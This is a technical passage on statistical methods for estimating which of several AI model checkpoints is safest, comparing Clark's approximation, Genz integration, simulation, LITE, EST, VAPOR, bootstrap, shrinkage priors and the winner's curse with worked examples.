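Calculating A's probability directly runs into the second problem. A's rivals are B, with a narrow curve, and C, with a very wide one. Clark's formulas correctly give the larger of B and C a mean of 81.2 and a standard deviation of 2.1. But its true distribution has a long upper tail, from the cases in which C is excellent, and this tail pulls the mean above the median, which is about 80.7. The recursion uses a Gaussian centred on 81.2 instead, which overstates how hard B and C are to beat, so it gives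 A 30.3% rather than 32.3%. If we calculated B's probability the same way, the three probabilities would add up to 96%.

An error of two percentage points is tolerable in a report, but it is enough to change the ranking when the candidates are this close. It also arises when one candidate has had much less testing than the others, which is the case that matters here. A sum that differs from 100% is a useful sign of error. Rescaling the probabilities to sum to 100% would not correct the individual errors, and probabilities that already sum to exactly 100% can still be wrong.

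Transport researchers had similar trouble. In *An Investigation of the Accuracy of the Clark Approximation*, Horowitz, Sparmann and Daganzo (1982) found that the approximation was satisfactory in many of their experiments but produced worrying errors in others. They also found it difficult or impossible to tell these cases apart without a more accurate method. In *Improved Algorithms for Estimating Choice Probabilities in the Multinomial Probit Model*, Langdon (1984) called the errors "occasionally unacceptably large" and proposed a different recursive structure.

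With four or more candidates, the order in which they join the maximum can affect the result. Sources disagree about how much this matters. *Advances in Computation of the Maximum of a Set* (Sinha, Zhou and Shenoy, 2007) uses the recursion to calculate delays in computer chips, and gets more accurate results by choosing the order from a table of known errors. In Hennig's initial experiments, the gain from reordering seemed almost always negligible. On the rover's terrain, Kučera and Zimmermann found that different orders typically changed the mean by less than 0.1% and the standard deviation by less than 0.35%. Order doesn't affect A's probability above, because that calculation combines only two rivals.

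Kučera and Zimmermann also found that the recursion's standard deviation for a single maximum was typically within 1.4% of the truth. When they combined many maxima along a planned path, however, the total was 3.5% to 6.1% too low at the median, mostly because the covariances between the maxima were wrong. This error should matter less in a safety comparison, which needs only one final maximum. But when candidates share prompts, the recursion relies on approximate covariances at every step after the first.

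When the candidates are independent, a team has no reason to accept these errors, because the one-dimensional integral is exact and nearly as fast. Clark's method is most useful for checking results by hand.

### Numerical integration for correlated candidates

For correlated candidates, the standard tool is a method by Alan Genz. Its central idea is to turn an integral over unbounded space into one over the unit cube (Nascimento and Shaby, 2020, *A Vecchia Approximation for High-Dimensional Gaussian Cumulative Distribution Functions*).

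The method first rewrites the correlated differences in terms of independent standard Gaussians, so that the first difference depends only on the first Gaussian, the second difference on the first two, and so on. Because the first difference must be positive, the first Gaussian is limited to a known range, which has a known probability. Once the program picks a value in that range, the second requirement limits the second Gaussian in the same way, and the program continues through the list. Multiplying the probabilities of all the ranges gives one estimate of the answer. The position within each range is a number from 0 to 1, so the possible choices fill a cube, and the answer is the average estimate over that cube.

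The program could choose points in the cube at random, but the more popular version, by Genz and Frank Bretz, spreads them evenly. This is called quasi-Monte Carlo, and it has smaller errors with many points. It is much more efficient than drawing complete sets of true safeties and counting the winners, because every point contributes a probability rather than just a win or a loss.

Connors and colleagues measured speed and accuracy on 8,075 randomly generated problems for each number of options. One method they tested, by Mendell and Elston, also multiplies conditional probabilities, but it needs no sampling because it replaces each conditional distribution with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance.

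| Method | Time, 5 options | Errors above 0.1 point | Time, 15 options | Errors above 0.1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mendell–Elston | 0.0014 s | 0.9% | 0.014 s | 0.3% |
| Genz, 500 points | 0.030 s | 0.0% | 0.42 s | 3.6% |
| High-precision integration | 0.66 s | reference | 22 s | reference |

These figures favor Mendell–Elston, and Connors and colleagues recommend it for wider use, but it was less accurate when the correlations dominated the covariance matrix, where the sampling methods did better. Scores from similar checkpoints tested on shared prompts are likely to have a covariance matrix of this kind. Mendell–Elston also has no known bound on its error and no setting that makes it more accurate, whereas Genz's method becomes more accurate with more points. A team choosing among ten checkpoints needs the calculation only once, so it can use Genz's method with many thousands of points.

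Two situations call for a stronger method. The first is when the probability is very small, and a team wants to know whether a weak candidate's chance of being the safest is one in a thousand or one in a million. Minimax exponential tilting shifts the sampling towards the region of interest and weights each point to correct for the shift. It chooses the shift that minimizes the largest possible weight, so that a few points don't dominate the average.

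The other situation is a very large number of candidates. The computing time for minimax tilting grows with the cube of the number of dimensions. A 2023 version reduces this to linear growth by letting each variable depend on only a limited set of the others, and it has been used on a groundwater dataset with more than twenty thousand measurements. Nascimento and Shaby use a similar approximation with Genz's method, and computed a probability in 10,000 dimensions in under a minute on 40 processor cores. The approximation works well for measurements on a map, where nearby points carry most of the information about each point. For checkpoints tested on the same prompts, there may be no small group of other checkpoints that does the same, but this matters little in practice because nobody chooses among ten thousand checkpoints.

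### Why expectation propagation can fail

Expectation propagation is a fast approximation that avoids sampling. To find the probability that C is the safest, it replaces the condition "C is safer than A" with a smooth Gaussian factor, does the same for "C is safer than B", and adjusts the factors in turn until the means and variances are consistent. *Gaussian Probabilities and Expectation Propagation* (Cunningham, Hennig and Lacoste-Julien, 2011) found that it is highly accurate when the region is a rectangular box. It is often accurate for regions with slanted sides too, but it can be almost arbitrarily wrong for them.

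The region where C is the safest is a wedge whose slanted sides are the planes C = A and C = B. Converting to differences straightens the wedge into an orthant, which is a kind of box, but expectation propagation gives the same answer in both forms because the conversion only turns the slant into correlation between the differences. At a correlation of 0.94, the conditions that C is safer than A and that C is safer than B are nearly the same, and the method partly counts them twice, giving C a probability of 33.8% instead of 35.3%.

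That error is tolerable with two rivals. If C faced ten well-tested checkpoints of about equal safety, ten nearly identical conditions would be overcounted, and the error could be much larger. This would not be visible in the output, so it is safer to use Genz's method and check a few cases against high-precision integration.

### The expected maximum

Clark's first formula also gives the expected true safety of whichever candidate is best. This is 80.56% for A and B alone, and adding C raises it to 81.56%. C raises it despite having the lowest score of the three because it has a real chance of being much safer than the others.

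Kučera and Zimmermann cite a known result that if one candidate's mean rises slightly, the expected maximum rises by that amount times the candidate's probability of being the largest, and therefore the safest. For example, raising C's mean by 0.1 points would raise the expected maximum by about 0.035 points.

With more candidates the expected maximum grows, but more and more slowly. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates exact values for up to 200 independent candidates with equal means. The first column of results below gives these values for a standard error of one point, as points above the common mean:

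| Candidates | Independent errors | Errors with correlation 0.8 | Upper bound $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 1.18 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.52 | 1.79 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.69 | 2.15 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 1.01 | 2.80 |
| 200 | 2.75 | 1.23 | 3.26 |

The bound in the last column is standard, and Nobel (2023) notes in *Gaussian Extreme Values* that it holds even when the candidates aren't independent. It shows the shape of the growth but is far too high for the handful of checkpoints a team would usually consider.

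*Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution* (Owen and Steck, 1962) shows that when every pair of errors has the same correlation $\rho$, the moments of the order statistics follow from the independent case. If $\rho$ is positive, we can split each error into a part that all the candidates share, with a fraction $\rho$ of the variance, and an independent part of its own. The shared part shifts every candidate equally and averages zero, so the expected maximum error is $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ times its value for independent errors. At a correlation of 0.8, the expected maximum error is lower for fifty candidates than for five independent ones.

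The covariances are also estimates, and errors in them affect the results computed from them. *Comparison and Anti-Concentration Bounds for Maxima of Gaussian Random Vectors* (Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and Kato, 2013) cites a bound on this effect for candidates with equal means. If no entry of the covariance matrix is off by more than $\Delta$, the expected maximum is off by at most $2\sqrt{2\Delta \ln n}$. With ten candidates and errors of up to 0.1 squared points, the bound is 1.36 points, nearly as large as the 1.54 in the table. The actual error would usually be much smaller, but the bound is too loose to rely on.

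Unequal standard errors can matter more than the number of candidates. *A Formula for the Expected Value of the Maximum* works out a case with 49 candidates, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a 50th with mean 0.1. The expected maximum is 2.25 if the 50th also has a standard deviation of 1, and 5.26 if its standard deviation is 10.

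## Simulation and fast approximations

Most teams can use Monte Carlo simulation instead of computing the integrals. A computer draws a possible value for every checkpoint's true safety from the Gaussian estimate, records which checkpoint ranks highest, and repeats this many thousands of times. The share of draws in which a checkpoint ranks highest estimates its probability of being the safest. The simulation takes about ten lines of code.

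### Drawing true scores and counting winners

If the checkpoints' errors are independent, the program takes each checkpoint's mean and adds its standard error times a random number from the standard normal distribution. One draw for A, B and C might give 80.6%, 79.1% and 82.3%, so C wins. The next might give 79.5%, 80.9% and 76.2%, so B wins.

If the candidates answered the same prompts, the draws have to reproduce the covariance. The usual way is to find a lower triangular matrix $L$ with $LL^{\mathsf T} = V$, the Cholesky factor, and compute $\theta = m + Lz$, where $z$ is a list of independent standard Gaussian numbers. For checkpoints D and E, which scored 80% and 79% on the same 1,000 prompts, this gives

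$$\theta_D = 80 + 1.265\,z_1, \qquad \theta_E = 79 + 1.028\,z_1 + 0.777\,z_2.$$

Changing $z_1$ shifts the scores of both checkpoints, much as an easy set of prompts would, while changing $z_2$ shifts only E's. With $z_1 = -0.5$ and $z_2 = 1.5$, D scores 79.4% and E scores 79.7%, so E is higher in that draw. Over many draws, D scores higher 89% of the time, which matches the exact formula.

Menet and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to work out how many draws are enough. If $\hat p_i$ is the share of $n$ draws that candidate $i$ wins, then

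$$\Pr\left(|\hat p_i - p_i| \ge \epsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}.$$

The right-hand side falls to $\delta$ once $n$ reaches $\ln(2/\delta)/(2\epsilon^2)$. An estimate within one percentage point with 95% confidence corresponds to $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, which gives about 18,400 draws. The bound holds for any value of $p_i$, so it is usually pessimistic. For C, 18,400 draws would give a 95% margin of about 0.7 points.

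The bound covers one candidate at a time. With thirty candidates, about 35,500 draws are enough to put every estimate within one point at once with 95% confidence, and a laptop can do that in well under a second. The number of draws grows with the square of the precision, so getting one candidate within a tenth of a point takes 1.8 million.

Too few draws can put close candidates in the wrong order. C's exact probability of being the safest is 35.3%, three points above A's 32.3%. With 1,000 draws, A would come out ahead of C about one time in eight, and with 18,400 it almost never would. A and B have equal probabilities, but a simulation will nearly always put one slightly ahead, so a report should round the figures enough to hide the difference. More draws make the arithmetic more precise but add no evidence about C, which has still answered only 100 prompts.

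Simulation also works when the estimates aren't Gaussian. For example, a team whose checkpoints almost never fail can repeatedly draw each checkpoint's failure rate from its beta distribution and count how often each has the lowest rate.

Simulation is enough for a few dozen checkpoints. It uses the whole covariance matrix and has no hidden approximation error, and the team can make it as precise as needed by drawing more samples.

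### When there are thousands of candidates

Few teams will ever have thousands of checkpoints, but they can easily have thousands of configurations. Twenty checkpoints, fifty system prompts and ten sampling settings make 10,000 combinations. Nobody would run a full safety test on each, but a statistical model fitted to a few hundred tests could estimate a mean and standard error for every combination. Chemists who screen molecules also have too many candidates to test each one fully.

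*Thompson sampling*, a modern form of Thompson's proposal for treating patients, draws one set of possible true values and next tries the option that is best in that draw. *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) deals with sets of options too large for a program to search for the best one, even in a single draw. It trains a language model to generate each option with a probability equal to its chance of being the best.

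With $N$ candidates, a typical probability of being best is around $1/N$, so an estimate with an error of one percentage point is useless when $N$ is 10,000. The error has to be smaller than $1/N$, and by Hoeffding's bound the number of draws needed then grows with $N^2$. Each draw from a full covariance matrix takes about $N^2$ operations, so the total number of operations grows with $N^4$. On a grid of 2,500 points, Menet and colleagues needed more than $N^2$ draws, or over six million, to get a smooth set of estimates.

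This is probably too pessimistic for a rough answer, because Hoeffding's bound doesn't account for the low variance of rare-event counts. If 10,000 candidates were equally likely to be the best, a million draws would give each about 100 wins, with a typical error of 10. But each draw would still take about 50 million multiplications, and a search that updates its probabilities after each trial has to repeat the whole simulation every time.

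### How LITE works

LITE stands for Linear-Time Independence-based Estimators. Its first step is to throw away the covariances and treat the candidates as independent. Each probability then comes from the one-dimensional integral, in which the shared product

$$g(x) = \prod_j \Phi\!\left(\frac{x - m_j}{\sigma_j}\right),$$

with candidate $i$'s own factor divided out, is the distribution of its best rival. Menet and colleagues prove how many points the program needs for a given accuracy. For A, B and C, 356 values of $x$ guarantee an error below one percentage point.

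The number of points grows roughly in proportion to the accuracy, so the integral becomes slow for very long lists. LITE therefore replaces the distribution of the best rival with a Gaussian. The two-candidate formula then gives the answer directly:

$$p_i \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{m_i - r_i}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + s_i^2}}\right),$$

where $r_i$ and $s_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of the Gaussian that stands in for the best rival. LITE comes in a fast version, F-LITE, and a more accurate one, A-LITE, which choose these two numbers differently.

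F-LITE sets every $s_i$ to zero and gives all candidates the same $r_i$, a threshold $\kappa$. A candidate's probability of being safest becomes its probability of exceeding that threshold:

$$q_i = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m_i - \kappa}{\sigma_i}\right), \qquad \text{with } \kappa \text{ chosen so that } \sum_i q_i = 1.$$

The best of a very large number of similar candidates is fairly predictable, so a fixed number can stand in for it. Raising $\kappa$ lowers every $q_i$, so only one value of $\kappa$ makes the $q_i$ add up to one. A program can find that value by binary search, which halves the range of possible values at each step.

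For A, B and C, the search starts with the range 79.43 to 81.75. The three probabilities add up to 90% at the midpoint, 80.59, so that threshold is too high. They add up to 139% at the next midpoint, 80.01, which is too low. At the next two, 80.30 and 80.45, they add up to 114% and 102%. After ten halvings the range is about 0.002 points wide, and the threshold is about 80.47. A and B each exceed it with probability $\Phi(-0.47) = 32\%$, and C with probability $\Phi(-1.47/4.07) = 36\%$. The exact values are 32.3% and 35.3%.

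This is better than one should expect from three candidates, whose best value is not at all predictable. With only two, F-LITE's answer works out to

$$q_1 = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m_1 - m_2}{\sigma_1 + \sigma_2}\right).$$

The exact formula for independent candidates has $\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}$ in the denominator, which is always smaller than F-LITE's denominator, so F-LITE understates the leader's chances. If D and E had answered separate prompts, F-LITE would give D a 65% probability of being safer, but the correct figure is 71%. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026), which extends F-LITE to curves other than $\Phi$, calls it a highly accurate approximation to Thompson sampling. That may well be true for long lists of candidates, but it doesn't justify using F-LITE on a short one.

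A-LITE keeps the uncertainty about the best rival. It fits a Gaussian to $g$ by matching the quartiles, the values below which a quarter and three quarters of the distribution lie. The Gaussian's mean is halfway between the quartiles, and its standard deviation is the distance between them divided by 1.349. For each candidate, A-LITE then divides the fitted Gaussian's distribution function by the candidate's own and matches quartiles again to describe that candidate's best rival.

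Dividing a fitted Gaussian by another distribution function does not always give a proper distribution function. To prevent this, A-LITE caps the fitted standard deviation at the candidate's own standard error. It also computes a simpler estimate, suited to unlikely winners, that skips the division, and keeps the higher of the two estimates for each candidate. Finally, it rescales the results to add up to one.

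On the three checkpoints, this makes A-LITE the less accurate version. The quartiles of $g$ are 80.33 and 82.11, so the fitted Gaussian has a mean of 81.22 and a standard deviation of 1.31. A and B have standard errors of 1.00, so the program reduces 1.31 to 1.00 for both and underestimates their chances, at 27% each. C gets 35%, which is correct. But the three chances add up to 90%, and rescaling them to 100% raises C to 39%.

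Matching the quartiles of each candidate's best rival directly would avoid this problem. It gives A 31.6% and C 35.4%. The figure for A is more accurate than the 30.3% from Clark's recursion, because quartiles are less sensitive to the long tail that C creates. The only reason A-LITE does not use direct matching is that the computation required grows with the square of the number of candidates, which does not matter for three.

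### EST and VAPOR

Two older methods make the same independence assumption. *Optimization as Estimation with Gaussian Processes in Bandit Settings* (Wang, Zhou and Jegelka, 2015) proposed EST, short for "estimation", which uses the expected value of the best candidate as the threshold. A candidate is the best if it is above the threshold and all the others are below it, so the probability of that event is a lower bound on its probability of being best. The true probability can be higher because a candidate can also be the best when several are above the threshold or none is.

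For the three checkpoints, the threshold is 81.56%. To reach it, A and B would each have to be more than 1.5 standard errors better than their scores, while C would have to be only about 0.6 standard errors better. After rescaling, EST therefore gives C a 74% probability of being the safest, more than twice the correct figure.

Wang and colleagues meant the numbers for choosing which option to try next, not for a report, and only their order matters for that choice. In their tests on one-dimensional random functions, EST needed a median of 23 trials to find its best value, compared with 53 for a standard method. The standard method adds a multiple of the standard error to each mean and raises the multiple as the trials go on. The median shortfall was zero for both methods, although EST's average shortfall was slightly larger.

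VAPOR comes from reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue (2023), in *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right*, start from how good a candidate is on average in the cases where it turns out to be the best. If candidate $i$ is the best with probability $p_i$, this average is at most

$$m_i + \sigma_i\sqrt{2\ln(1/p_i)}.$$

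The less likely a candidate is to be the best, the higher the limit on how far its true value exceeds its score, on average, when it is the best. Weighting the resulting limits on the candidates' true values by the $p_i$ and adding them gives an upper bound on the expected true value of the best candidate. VAPOR chooses the probabilities that maximize this bound. These generally differ from the true probabilities, but Tarbouriech and colleagues prove that they can be far off only if the bound is loose.

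VAPOR's results on small grid worlds looked similar to the average of 1,000 sampled solutions. Menet and colleagues later found that a binary search almost the same as F-LITE's solves VAPOR's problem.

They also show that F-LITE maximises an expression of the same form with a smaller bonus, $\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(p_i))/p_i$ standard errors. This bonus is the average of the top share $p_i$ of a standard bell curve, and no event with probability $p_i$ can have a higher average, so it is the tightest limit of its kind for a Gaussian. For a candidate with a one-in-three chance, F-LITE's bonus is 1.09 standard errors and VAPOR's is 1.48. VAPOR is therefore too generous to candidates with large standard errors, as C's 45% shows:

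| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact integral | 32% | 32% | 35% |
| F-LITE | 32% | 32% | 36% |
| A-LITE | 30% | 30% | 39% |
| VAPOR | 28% | 28% | 45% |
| EST, rescaled | 13% | 13% | 74% |

### Accuracy and speed on long lists

Menet and colleagues tested the methods on lists of hundreds of candidates. They measured error by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute errors over all candidates. It is also the most that a method can misjudge the probability that the best candidate belongs to any particular group. The table gives the average distance in percentage points:

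| Method | Independent candidates | Random function, 1 dimension | Random function, 2 dimensions | Drop-wave function | Quadcopter controllers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EST | 11.5 | 45.6 | 15.1 | 5.2 | 14.3 |
| VAPOR | 9.9 | 37.0 | 15.7 | 5.7 | 17.2 |
| F-LITE | 4.7 | 13.7 | 10.9 | 4.9 | 11.1 |
| A-LITE | 3.8 | 14.1 | 7.5 | 4.3 | 8.7 |
| Exact integral, covariance ignored | 0.0 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 3.9 | 9.0 |

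The first column of results uses artificial candidates with no covariance, so all the error there comes from the approximations. In the other four, the candidates are points on a function being maximised, and neighbouring points have similar values. The drop-wave function is a standard test function with many ripples, and the quadcopter column compares controller settings for a small simulated aircraft. The reference values in these four columns come from simulation with the full covariance matrix.

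The bottom row gives the error that comes only from ignoring covariance. This is nearly all of A-LITE's error on the quadcopter problem, so a better approximation to the integral would not have helped there. It is about half of the error on the one-dimensional functions. LITE does better than EST and VAPOR nearly everywhere, although on the drop-wave function the differences are within the margin of error for some pairs.

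Menet and colleagues also noticed that the estimates on artificial candidates seemed to get more accurate as the list grew, so they may be less accurate for a team with only three or ten checkpoints.

LITE's main advantage is speed. If the allowed error shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of candidates, doubling $N$ multiplies the computation by about 16 for simulation, a little over 4 for the integral, and a little over 2 for LITE. Simulation also has to store the whole covariance matrix, while LITE needs only the means and standard errors. In one drop-wave experiment with 625 candidates, a very precise simulation took 915 seconds on a graphics processor each time the program updated its estimates.

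In a search over 10,000 candidates that recalculated every probability at each of 800 steps, LITE took 30 seconds, while the one-dimensional integral would have taken an estimated 21 days. A single calculation would have taken about 0.04 seconds with LITE and about 38 minutes with the integral. For one ranking, 38 minutes is tolerable, and for ten checkpoints the integral finishes almost instantly.

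### What goes wrong when covariance is ignored

Menet and colleagues use Slepian's lemma to explain the effect of ignoring covariance. If no covariance among a set of Gaussian variables is negative, their expected maximum is no higher than that of independent Gaussian variables with the same means and variances. Errors that move together leave less room for one candidate to get ahead of the rest. A method that assumes independence therefore overestimates how good the best candidate is, which makes the leaders look less likely to be the best and spreads the probability too evenly.

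This bias can be useful for choosing what to try next. Wang and colleagues rely on it in their proof that EST's losses stay limited, because a threshold that is too high makes the program explore more. The bias isn't useful in a safety report. D's probability of being safer than E falls from 89% to 71% if the team ignores the covariance, and to 65% if it also uses F-LITE.

However, the lemma is about the expected maximum and does not guarantee that each candidate's probability is too cautious. Menet and colleagues prove a second result that illustrates this. Suppose ten checkpoints have equal scores and equal standard errors, and eight of them are independent of all the others. The remaining two are near-copies with almost perfectly correlated errors, as two checkpoints saved a few training steps apart could be. The near-copies effectively split one of nine equal chances, so each is the safest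 with probability 5.6%, and each of the other eight with probability 11.1%. A method that assumes independence gives all ten 10%, nearly double the correct probability for each near-copy.

In that example, one covariance out of 45 determines which two candidates lose half their probability, and no method can identify them without reading the covariances. Menet and colleagues conclude that an unbiased method must in general read the whole covariance matrix, so its running time grows at least with $N^2$. LITE can be faster only because it accepts some bias. With ten checkpoints there are only 45 covariances to read, so accepting the bias gains nothing.

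Candidates tested on the same prompts violate the independence assumption, and Miller expects positive correlations even between unrelated models. The correlation also differs from pair to pair. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Agreement was higher between models that shared a developer or base architecture or were similar in size, and more accurate models agreed more. Two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. Checkpoints from a single training run share a developer, architecture and size.

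### Subtracting a shared covariance

If every pair of candidates has the same covariance $c$, the team can correct for it by subtracting $c$ from every variance and setting all the covariances to zero. This removes the error that all the candidates share, which has variance $c$ and can't change their order.

Each candidate's probability depends only on the differences between candidates. The difference between $i$ and $j$ has variance $V_{ii} + V_{jj} - 2c$ before the subtraction and $(V_{ii} - c) + (V_{jj} - c)$ after it, which is the same. The covariance between the differences $\theta_i - \theta_j$ and $\theta_i - \theta_k$ is $V_{ii} - c - c + c = V_{ii} - c$ before and $V_{ii} - c$ after. The means don't change either, so every candidate's probability stays the same.

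For D and E, subtracting 1.30 squared points leaves variances of 0.30 and 0.36. The variance of the gap is still 0.66, and the probability is 89%. This subtraction matters just as much with more candidates. Suppose three checkpoints score 80%, 79% and 78%, each with a variance of 1.60, and every covariance is 1.30. If the team ignores the covariance, the integral gives the leader a 66% probability of being safest. Subtracting 1.30 from each variance first gives the correct probability of 90%.

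The subtraction works only if $c$ is no larger than the smallest variance, since a variance can't be negative. This is always true when each candidate gives one answer to each of the same independent prompts and each answer is scored as either safe or unsafe. It can fail in other designs, for instance when the candidates answered different numbers of prompts.

Subtracting the average covariance from every variance does not work when the covariances differ. In the earlier case where only A and B shared prompts, with a covariance of 0.8, C's probability of being safest was 38.2%. Ignoring the covariance gives 35.3%, and subtracting the average of 0.27 gives 35.9%, which is only slightly closer.

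With three candidates, the covariances can often still be removed. Choosing a number $b_i$ for each candidate and subtracting $b_i + b_j$ from every entry $V_{ij}$, including $2b_i$ from each variance, also leaves the distribution of the differences unchanged. Because there are three covariances and three such numbers, all the covariances can be made zero. For A, B and C the numbers are 0.4, 0.4 and −0.4. The new variances are 0.20, 0.20 and 17.39, and the integral for independent candidates now gives C the correct 38.2%. The method fails only if one of the new variances is negative.

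Four candidates have six covariances but only four numbers to adjust, $b_1$ to $b_4$. Suppose a team has two checkpoints from each of two training runs, with a covariance of 1.4 within each run and 1.0 between runs. Canceling the covariances within the runs requires $b_1 + b_2$ and $b_3 + b_4$ to both equal 1.4, so the four numbers must add up to 2.8. Canceling those between the runs requires $b_1 + b_3$ and $b_2 + b_4$ to both equal 1.0, so the same four numbers must add up to 2.0, which is impossible if they also add up to 2.8.

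A team in this position should simulate with the full covariance matrix. With thousands of candidates, it could instead subtract a typical covariance from each variance, as long as none becomes negative, then run LITE and check the leading candidates by simulation. That simulation should include the covariances among the leaders, because near-copies are most likely to appear close together at the top of the list.

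## Priors, bootstraps and the inflated score of the winner

The 35% chance that checkpoint C is safer than both A and B could be a posterior probability, which is a belief about true safety based on the test results. It could also be how often C would get the top score if the team repeated the whole test with fresh prompts, 100 for C and 1,600 for each of the others.

The posterior probability that a model is the safest can differ greatly from how often it would come first in repeated tests. Suppose the true safeties are 80.1% for A, 80.0% for B and 79.0% for C. Anyone who knew these numbers would be certain that A is the safest, yet C would still come first in about a quarter of repeated tests, because a score from 100 prompts varies so much. The frequency helps predict whether another laboratory would get the same winner, but a team deciding what to release wants the posterior probability.

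### When the bootstrap agrees with the posterior

The usual way to estimate the frequency is the bootstrap, which re-ranks the candidates on random redraws of the team's prompts. For A, B and C it gives almost the same figures as the integral, because both methods put a bell curve of about the same width around the same measured scores.

*Bayesian and Empirical Bayesian Bootstrapping* (2026) shows that the ordinary bootstrap is a Bayesian method with an uninformative prior. It concludes that reading a bootstrap histogram as a posterior, though formally incorrect, "isn't so incorrect after all". *Posterior distribution of nondifferentiable functions* (Kitagawa, Montiel Olea and colleagues, 2020) proves that the bootstrap distribution and the posterior agree in large samples for any quantity that changes only a little when the scores change a little, such as the true safety of the best candidate.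 This result doesn't cover which candidate is best, because a tiny change in the scores can change the winner. However, the two methods' probabilities that each candidate is best still agree as long as both distributions are close to the same Gaussian.

The agreement does not hold when there are very few failures, because the bootstrap, like the binomial formula, treats a checkpoint with no failures as perfect. Kitagawa and colleagues also warn that a range can summarize the posterior well and still contain the true value less often than its stated level in repeated tests.

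### Near ties

The bootstrap is much worse at the job people usually give it, which is to say how often the same candidate would win again. Take two checkpoints, and let $\delta$ be the true gap between them divided by the standard error of the measured gap. On a fresh test, the first gets the higher score with probability $\Phi(\delta)$. The bootstrap doesn't know $\delta$ and starts from the measured gap, which already contains chance error. Its answer is therefore

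$$\Phi(\delta + Z),$$

where $Z$ is a random draw from the standard normal distribution.

If the two checkpoints are exactly tied, the right answer is 50%, but the bootstrap estimate is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. One time in five, it gives one of the two at least a 90% chance of winning. More prompts don't help, because the error in the measured gap and the spread of the resamples shrink at the same rate.

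Hall and Miller (2009) prove the general version of this in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking*. In one of their examples, five candidates are tied, so each should have an average rank of 3. If one of them scores one standard error too high, the bootstrap gives it an average rank of 1.95, and the variance of its rank falls from 2 to 1.4. The bootstrap therefore ranks the candidate too high and understates the uncertainty in its rank. It still gets the set of possible ranks right in large samples, and it works well when the true gaps between candidates are large compared with the errors.

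Despite this, the same number can still be valid as a posterior probability. Two real checkpoints are almost never exactly equally safe, and the measured gap is evidence about which one is safer.

Hall and Miller's repair is the m-out-of-n bootstrap, which draws only $m$ prompts out of $n$ each time. Smaller resamples are noisier, so a small measured gap counts for less, and the answer for two checkpoints becomes

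$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{m/n}\,(\delta + Z)\right).$$

For tied candidates this gets close to 50% when $m$ is a small share of $n$, but it also understates real differences. If the true gap is two standard errors, the better checkpoint would win 98% of fresh tests, but with $m$ at a tenth of $n$ the method typically reports 74%. Hall and Miller prove that the method works if every gap is either much smaller than the error of the full test or much larger than the error of the small resamples. But a team choosing among similar checkpoints is likely to see gaps in between, of one or two standard errors.

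They also tried it on 75 Australian secondary schools, ranked by the share of final exams that earned a credit. The ordinary bootstrap gave 95% ranges that averaged more than 14 places wide. Resampling about a third of the exams made the ranges 58% wider, and one school's range covered 81% of the places.

### What a flat prior assumes

A posterior needs a prior, a belief about the candidates from before the test. Using the measured score as the posterior's mean and the standard error as its standard deviation assumes a flat prior, under which every value of true safety was equally likely beforehand. For C, 65% and 95% would have been as plausible as 80%. I doubt any developer believes that, since C comes from the same training run as A and B.

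A more reasonable prior says that checkpoints of this kind vary around some average $\mu$ with a standard deviation $s$. If a candidate has a score $m_i$ with standard error $\sigma_i$, and its errors are independent of the other candidates' errors, the posterior mean is

$$\mu + h_i\,(m_i - \mu), \qquad h_i = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + \sigma_i^2},$$

and the posterior variance is $h_i\sigma_i^2$. The weight $h_i$ is close to 1 for a precise score and close to 0 for a noisy one, so noisy scores move most of the way back to the average. This is called shrinkage. With $\mu = 80$ and $s = 1$, the three checkpoints come out as follows:

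| Checkpoint | Score | Standard error | Weight on the score | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation | Probability of being safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80.0% | 1.0 | 50% | 80.0% | 0.71 | 33% |
| B | 80.0% | 1.0 | 50% | 80.0% | 0.71 | 33% |
| C | 79.0% | 4.1 | 6% | 79.9% | 0.97 | 34% |

C's 100 prompts now have little effect, so its curve is almost identical to the prior. C keeps a slight lead only because the team knows less about it than about A and B. The expected true safety of the best candidate falls from 81.6% under the flat prior to 80.7%.

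The probabilities change little here because there are only three candidates. If nine checkpoints had A's results and C were the tenth, a flat prior would give C a 27% chance of being the safest, and the prior above would give it 15%. The flat prior favours the least-tested candidate, and this effect gets stronger as the number of well-tested candidates grows.

Shrinkage can also reverse a ranking. A score of 83% on 100 prompts shrinks to 80.2%, while a score of 81% on 1,600 prompts shrinks to 80.5%. If all the standard errors are equal, the order stays the same and only the gaps get smaller.

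### The winner's curse

A flat prior also makes the winner's measured score the best guess for its true safety, whether it beat one rival or fifty. That can't be right for candidates that resemble one another, since good luck usually contributes to the top score. The tendency of the top score to overstate the true value is called the winner's curse.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for its size when the true values and the errors are both Gaussian. With $K$ candidates tested on the same number of prompts, the winner's score exceeds its true value on average by

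$$\kappa_K\,\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2 + e^2}}.$$

Here $s$ is again the spread of true safety, $e$ is the standard deviation of the errors that the candidates don't share, and $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ independent standard Gaussians (e.g. 1.03 for $K = 4$ and 1.54 for $K = 10$). Errors that all candidates share drop out.

Suppose $s$ is 1 point, and ten checkpoints each answer their own 1,000 prompts and score around 80%, which makes $e$ 1.26 points. The winner's score is then too high by 1.5 points on average. If all ten answer the same prompts and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the overstatement falls to 0.4 points, which is another reason to use the same prompts for every candidate.

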